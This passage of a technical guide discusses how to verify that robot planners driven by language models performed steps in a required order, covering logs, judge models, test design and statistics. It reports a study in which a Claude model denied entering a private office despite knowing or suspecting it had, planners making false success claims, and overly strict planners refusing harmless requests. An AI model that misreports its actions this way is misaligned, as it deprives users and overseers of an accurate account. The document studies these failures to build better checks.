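High confidence is a poor reason to skip a check when a broken order could do lasting harm. The model that sat down too early was 99% confident. An order violation happens at a particular step, and every model's confidence in the table was less informative about single actions than about the whole run. Recalibrated confidence can also mislead. If a developer chooses a and b using a final-state check, a recalibrated confidence of 95% means a 95% chance that the final state is right, but the order may still be wrong.

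### Mistakes and misreports

An overclaim can be an honest mistake, where everything available to the model suggested success, or a misreport, where the model had reason to think otherwise. Better sensors should reduce honest mistakes but won't necessarily affect misreports. The overclaim rates from VIGIL and *CodeActionBench* combine the two.

A study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a case that poor perception alone can't explain. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded honestly and safely when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely.

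In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. A firm "no" is a false statement when the model knows it went in, and even when the model only suspects this, the answer hides a doubt that the user would want to hear.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 62% is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. But the result shows that a recent and very capable model can make such denials. It is also a reason not to assume that a model that is honest in text conversations will report honestly when it controls a robot.

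As with the cup that skipped the tray, the final state in the office case may not show what the robot did, because a room may look the same after the robot leaves as it did before. If nobody kept a record of the run, the planner's answer may be the only evidence of whether the robot entered.

In the door example, by contrast, the model wrote that the door was still open, so anyone who read its reason could have spotted the problem despite the wrong label, "progress". It is therefore worth saving the planner's notes from each step and comparing them with its final claim. A note that the robot may have entered an office, followed by a flat denial, is a sign of a misreport. The absence of such a note proves little, since a planner that failed to detect its mistake won't have recorded it.

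### A second model as the judge

A second model can also watch the robot and judge the run. It didn't choose the steps, so it doesn't start with the planner's mistaken account of them unless its prompt includes the planner's summary. Its ability to detect a wrong order also depends on which images it gets and what question it has to answer.

Outside judges can recognise success well. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a model to predict whether a robot had completed its task from the instruction, ten frames of video and, where available, final frames from extra cameras. The judge's balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new recordings of a robot model that also appeared in its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on successful runs and accuracy on failed ones, so a judge that always answers "success" scores 50%.

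Claude Opus 5 claimed success on 49 attempts with the reference harness, and 13 of those claims were false. Such a judge, if it were 95% accurate on both successes and failures, would catch about 12 of the 13 false claims and wrongly reject about 2 of the 36 true ones. In practice it would probably do worse, because the robot and the tasks are different. RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.890 on 459 recordings from labs and robots that were new to it. The model it was built from scored 0.900 on the same recordings, so the extra training did not help there.

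Chen's test measures success without isolating order, and its ten frames can easily miss a brief step. If the frames are evenly spaced over a one-minute run, they are almost seven seconds apart. If a cup rests on the tray for three seconds, the chance that any frame shows it there is less than half. The judge could therefore see nearly the same ten frames from a correct run and one that skipped the tray.

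Other judges assess one step at a time. *Guardian* (2025) has two checks. The first uses the task, the proposed plan and an image of the starting scene to decide whether the plan is correct. The second compares images from before and after a single step. If the robot takes the cup straight to the table, the second check should pass that step, because the cup was in the gripper before and is on the table afterwards. Only the plan check could catch the missing tray. If the planner dropped the tray from the plan partway through, that check would miss the error unless the system also ran it on the new plan.

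Even a verifier that receives video may miss an ordering error if it is asked only about the result. The verifier in *VLA^2* (2025) receives a video of each step, but its prompts are about the result. For a pick-up, it is asked whether the named object "or anything else" is off the surface by the end, and not about what should have happened first. A robot that picked up a spoon instead of the cup could therefore get a "yes".

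The training data for *Capek 0.5* (2026) are closer to what a model would need to judge whether steps happened in the right order. Its examples of whole-task checking include everything the robot observed from the start of the run to the moment of the question, and nothing after it. If the cup was on the tray at some point, the input includes that moment. But the examples teach the model to judge whether the goal conditions hold and how far the task has progressed, and for many tasks it could learn to do that from the last few images alone.

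Tests on a physical robot in *KitchenVLM* (2026) suggest when a wrong order is easy to notice. The system uses a vision-language model to correct robot plans for tasks that a person has demonstrated on video. The initial plans failed in all 30 trials. In the burger task, the robot refused the first placing step because its gripper was empty, and the model worked out the right order from that refusal, without any images. In the pot task, the robot put an eggplant on top of the lid, and the model needed an image from the robot to find the problem. In the sandwich task, the plan left out slicing the tomato, which appeared only in the human video. The model added the cutting steps in 15 of 30 trials when it had a frame from that video, and in none without it.

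The burger steps physically had to happen in a certain order, so the mistake showed when the robot tried to carry them out. With the cup, no step fails when the order is wrong, and the last image looks right. To catch the mistake, a judge needs the instruction, images from the whole run and a question about the order, such as "Was the cup on the tray at any time before it first touched the table?" The judge should also have to identify the frame that shows the cup on the tray, so that a person can check the answer quickly.

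Before relying on a judge, a builder can test it on pairs of recordings that end in the same state. The robot follows the required order in one recording and breaks it in the other. A judge that uses only the final image will give both recordings the same verdict, so it will be right about exactly one in each pair.

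## Judging from the log whether an ordered task was done

A fixed program can score a run from its log, and it always gives the same log the same verdict. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores software agents this way.

This also works for a robot, but the tester has to settle several things before the first run.

### Before the first run

The tester starts by writing down the constraint, the goal and the edge cases, because without written criteria, observers can disagree about the same run. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else score the runs, which makes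 gaps in the wording easier to notice.

For the cup, the criteria might be: "The cup stands on the tray, with the gripper open, for at least one second before it first touches the table top. It is on the table when the run ends. If the cup touches the table too early, the run fails, even if the robot then redoes the steps in order."

The tester also needs a rule for runs that fail for reasons other than order. In *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions*, An and Ha (2026) trained robot policies to put red, green and blue cubes into a box in a stated order. On the physical robot, they restarted any trial with a failed grasp and left the failed attempt out of the score. This works for measuring order alone, but the resulting rate doesn't show how often the robot finishes the job.

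Someone should then prove that the task is possible. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) accepted a scene only if an expert program could carry out every version of the instruction from the same starting state, and only 566 of 1,006 candidate scenes passed. Without such a test, the planner is marked as failing tasks that no planner could do. A task may also leave the planner nothing to do. In 2% of the ordered tasks that Chang and colleagues inspected, everything the instruction asked for was already true at the start.

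### What to log

The log should come from a source that the planner can't write to. In a simulator, that source is the true state. On a physical robot, it could be a fixed camera, a scale under the tray and the sensors in the gripper. The planner's own notes belong in a separate file.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes the calls an agent proposes from the calls that run. If a gate refuses an out-of-order command, the command is still evidence about the planner, but a log that mixes proposed calls with executed ones would show a violation that never happened.

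The log must also record when each state occurred, because messages may not arrive in the order of the events they report. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs send messages on named channels called topics. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, point out that messages on one topic generally arrive in the order sent, but messages on different topics may not. The camera's message that the cup is on the table could arrive before the scale's earlier message that it is on the tray, making a correct run look like a violation.

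Their software stamps each message with its publication time, waits until every topic has at least one message, and passes on the earliest. This allows checking during the run, but a topic that publishes nothing holds up all the others. A tester who scores runs afterwards can sort the complete log by publication time.

### Comparing the verdict with the claim

The verifier should give separate verdicts on the goal and the order. Guo, Huang and colleagues use T for a run that reaches the goal, F for a run that satisfies every constraint in the instruction, and J for a run that does both:

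J = T ∧ F

If the constraints concern order, J is the same as ordered success. All four models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, reached the goal more often than they followed the instruction faithfully.

The verifier has to read the whole trace because, as Elkoussy and Perez note, a rule that something must eventually happen can't fail until the run is over. The log therefore needs a marker for the end of the run. Otherwise, a log that was cut off will look the same as the log of a robot that stopped early.

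They also combine many rules into one score, equal to 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. This score is useful for training, but a run with a serious violation can still score high. With ten equally weighted rules, a run that breaks only the required order scores 90%, so a required order should be judged pass or fail.

Only after the verifier has finished should the tester compare its verdict with the completion claim. A fixed rule should sort the claims, as in VIGIL, where Chen and colleagues convert each report to one of eight statuses. The table shows a complete comparison for 100 runs. **All its figures are invented.**

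| Result according to the verifier | Runs | Runs with a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, order kept (ordered success) | 62 | 60 |
| Goal reached, order broken | 18 | 17 |
| Goal missed, order kept | 14 | 5 |
| Goal missed, order broken | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The 80 runs in the first two rows pass a final-state check, but 18 of them (22.5%) broke the order. The violation rate across all 100 runs is slightly higher, at 24%, because it includes six runs that both broke the order and missed the goal.

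The planner reported success in 85 runs. Of these reports, 60 were correct and 25 (29%) were false. It reported success in 25 of the 38 runs that were not ordered successes (66%). A tester who checked only the final state would have accepted 77 of the 85 reports and concluded that 9% were false.

### Making the test sensitive to order

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Linear Decodability* that if a test always uses the same order, a high success rate can hide a failure to respond to the instruction. The remedy is to repeat the scene with the order reversed.

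Pressing two buttons in a set order is a good test because the final state can be the same whichever button the robot presses first. If each order is required in half of the runs, a planner that always starts with the left button gets half of them right. The tester should therefore pair runs that require opposite orders and count a pair as correct only if the planner kept the order in both. The same planner then scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores 25%.

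After each run, Ji and colleagues run the checker for every possible goal in the scene, not only the one for the instruction. For the buttons, they check both left-first and right-first. If only the checker for the other order passes, the robot pressed both buttons but in the wrong order. If both pass, a checker is probably too loose. For example, the presses left, right, left would satisfy F(a ∧ F b) for both orders.

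The best orders to test differ from the one the planner uses by default. *ManipScope* (2026) left the instruction blank to find the default of robot policies, and reports that they moved the red block first in 110 of 120 runs. If they had been asked to move red first, doing so would have been little evidence that they followed the instruction. With a language-model planner, a tester can find the default by asking for both results without specifying an order, and then require the opposite order.

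An and Ha created such a conflict through training. Their policies learned five of the six possible orders of the cubes, and the only learned order that began with red was red, blue, green. When instructed to follow the sixth order, red, green, blue, one policy succeeded in 65% of simulated runs, compared with an average of 86.6% on the orders it had practised. It put the blue cube in second in 20% of the runs.

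Examples can also lead a robot to depart from the instruction. *Any2Act* (2026) describes a policy that receives a demonstration along with the instruction. The robot kept the instructed order in 96.3% of trials when the demonstration matched the instruction, but in only 14% and 32% of trials on two order-sensitive tasks when the demonstration conflicted with it. If a planner's prompt contains example plans, it is worth including a few that use a different order from the instruction.

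An interruption tests whether the planner keeps the required order when its plan has to change. *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) splits an interrupted task into the part before the interruption (X₁) and the part after it (X₂), and requires the sequence X₁, Y, X₂, where Y is the interrupting task. In tests with several robots, GPT-6.1 Sol resumed 12 of 21 interrupted tasks. For the cup, a good time to interrupt is just before the robot first reaches the tray. The tester briefly blocks the tray so that the robot fails to place the cup, and the planner has to choose between trying again and going straight to the table.

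Some scheduled interruptions never happen because the robot fails first. *DiMuRe* (2026) counts every scheduled case in the success rate and separately reports the disturbances that were never applied. If a tester schedules 30 interruptions and the robot drops the cup before the interruption in six runs, the report should state that 30 were scheduled and 24 were applied.

*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) compares runs with no change, runs with a change partway through, and runs with the change present from the start. If the change is an obstacle blocking a tray, a planner that skips the tray in both of the last two conditions has trouble with blocked trays. If it skips the tray only when the obstacle appears partway through, difficulty with replanning is the more likely cause.

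The test should also include tasks in which order doesn't matter. A planner or gate that is too strict can do well on every ordered task but still refuse harmless requests or ask needless questions. *RoboValue* (2026) has a useful mixed case, in which the robot may do the steps in any order as long as it switches the lamp off before unplugging it. The tester can count it as an error if the planner, gate or verifier refuses any permitted order.

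### How many runs are enough

If each run has the same probability p of breaking the order, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a violation | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
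| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If 30 runs show no ordering violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. One violation in 30 runs raises that upper limit to about 15%. Only runs that got far enough to break the order should count towards the total.

For rates near 0% or 100%, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends Wilson or exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the usual approximation is unreliable there. In the invented example, the 95% Wilson interval is 15% to 33% for the share of final-state passes that contain a violation, and 21% to 40% for the share of success claims that are false.

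Comparing two planners takes many more runs than most robot tests include. According to the same survey, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs per planner. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error for ten runs at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

These calculations fail if the runs repeat the same few scenes. An and Ha ran each order five times in each of 20 layouts and used the layout as the unit when calculating their intervals. For the 65% success rate, the interval was 51% to 79%. A hundred independent runs would have given about 56% to 74%, so their 100 runs were only about as precise as 45 independent runs.

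In the worst case, the planner does the same thing every time it sees a scene. Thirty clean runs across three scenes then amount to three observations, and the true rate across new scenes could be as high as 63%. Running 30 scenes once each gives much better evidence about new scenes. For the same reason, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts objects instead of runs when the claim is about unseen objects. If a robot does several jobs without a reset, each job starts from the state the last one left, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating the whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence.

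Conditions can also change between sessions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. Testers comparing two planners should therefore alternate between them in one session, ideally without knowing which one is running.

### Testing the verifier

The verifier needs its own test, because even PARTNR's checkers, which a model adapted from verified examples, were wrong about 8% of the time. The tester can write short traces by hand, work out the right verdicts, and check whether the verifier gives the same ones.

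| Hand-made trace | Correct verdict on order | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tray, then table | kept | The verifier rejects good runs |
| Table only | broken | It checks only the final state |
| Table, tray, table | broken | It lets a later repair count |
| Cup passes above the table on its way to the tray, then goes to the table | kept | It treats "above" as "on" |
| Tray, then table, with the messages shuffled but the times intact | kept | It reads messages in order of arrival |
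| Tray, then the run ends | kept, but goal missed | It counts an unfinished run as a violation |
| One cup to the tray, another to the table | broken for the second cup | It doesn't track individual cups |

The bad traces should resemble mistakes a planner might make. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (2026) introduced six such errors into a correct laboratory procedure, including transferring material before opening its container and switching on a stirrer after using it.

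Another test keeps the log the same and changes the instruction. *RoboValue* scores one successful run against the original instruction and four altered versions. In the button example, a log that shows the left button pressed before the right must pass for "left first" and fail for "right first".

This test is especially important if the verifier is a learned model. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a model that scores robot runs from images. When the instruction named the wrong drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to runs that opened the right one. A second model, RoboReward-8B, also failed to distinguish between the drawers. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to runs that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to runs that opened the top one.

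Hand-made traces cover only the faults the tester thought of, so the tester should next run the verifier on real logs with human labels. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, reports 98% agreement between its verifier and the labels on 450 runs. Agreement alone can mislead when violations are rare, because a verifier that passes everything still agrees with most of the labels. The tester should report both the share of bad runs the verifier caught and the share of good runs it accepted.

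### When the sensors can't settle the order

Sometimes the log doesn't contain enough information for a verdict. The cup may reach the tray while the robot's arm blocks the camera, or two sensors may record events at almost the same moment. The verifier then needs a third answer, "undetermined". *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) gives the rule that a monitor should return a verdict only if it holds for every sequence of events that fits the observations.

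Suppose the cup first touched the tray at some time between a₁ and a₂, and first touched the table between b₁ and b₂. The robot kept the order if a₂ < b₁ and broke it if b₂ < a₁. If the two intervals overlap, the order is undetermined. When the times come from different devices, and each clock can be wrong by up to ε, the order can be determined only if the gap between the intervals is larger than 2ε.

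*VeriPhy* (2026), which checks generated videos, first confirms that both events happened and then compares their times. In one case, the first event fell between 1.62 and 1.67 seconds and the second between 2.33 and 7.96 seconds. Although the second interval is wide, it starts 0.66 seconds after the first ends, so the order is clear. If the times had come from two cameras whose clocks could each be half a second off, the combined error could have exceeded that gap, and the order would have been undetermined.

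A tester can reduce clock error with a time anchor, an event whose time is known independently. *SoK* (2026), a study of timing in computer security logs, uses this term for such an event. For example, tapping the tray in front of the camera at the start of each run lets the tester line up the camera's clock with the scale's.

Undetermined runs should stay in the results, because they are often the runs where the steps came close together or the view was poor. If five of the 62 ordered successes in the invented example had been undetermined, the tester should report a success rate of 57% to 62%. An and Ha likewise list separately the wrong cubes they saw enter the box, those they inferred from the robot's movements, and the cases they couldn't resolve.

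A person should review every undetermined run and every run in which the verifier's result contradicts the planner's report. In the invented example, the contradictions are the 25 false claims of success and the two ordered successes that the planner didn't report. A person should also review any run in which a broken order could have injured someone or done lasting damage, whatever the verifier's result.

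Some of the runs on which the planner and the verifier agree need review too, since both may depend on the same mislabelled camera image. Even if reviewers checked a random 20 of the 60 agreed successes and found no errors, there could plausibly still be as many as six among the 60. Reviewers should watch the recording and decide whether the task was done before they see the verifier's verdict or the planner's claim. If two reviewers disagree, the written criteria are probably unclear, and the tester should correct them and rescore all the saved logs.
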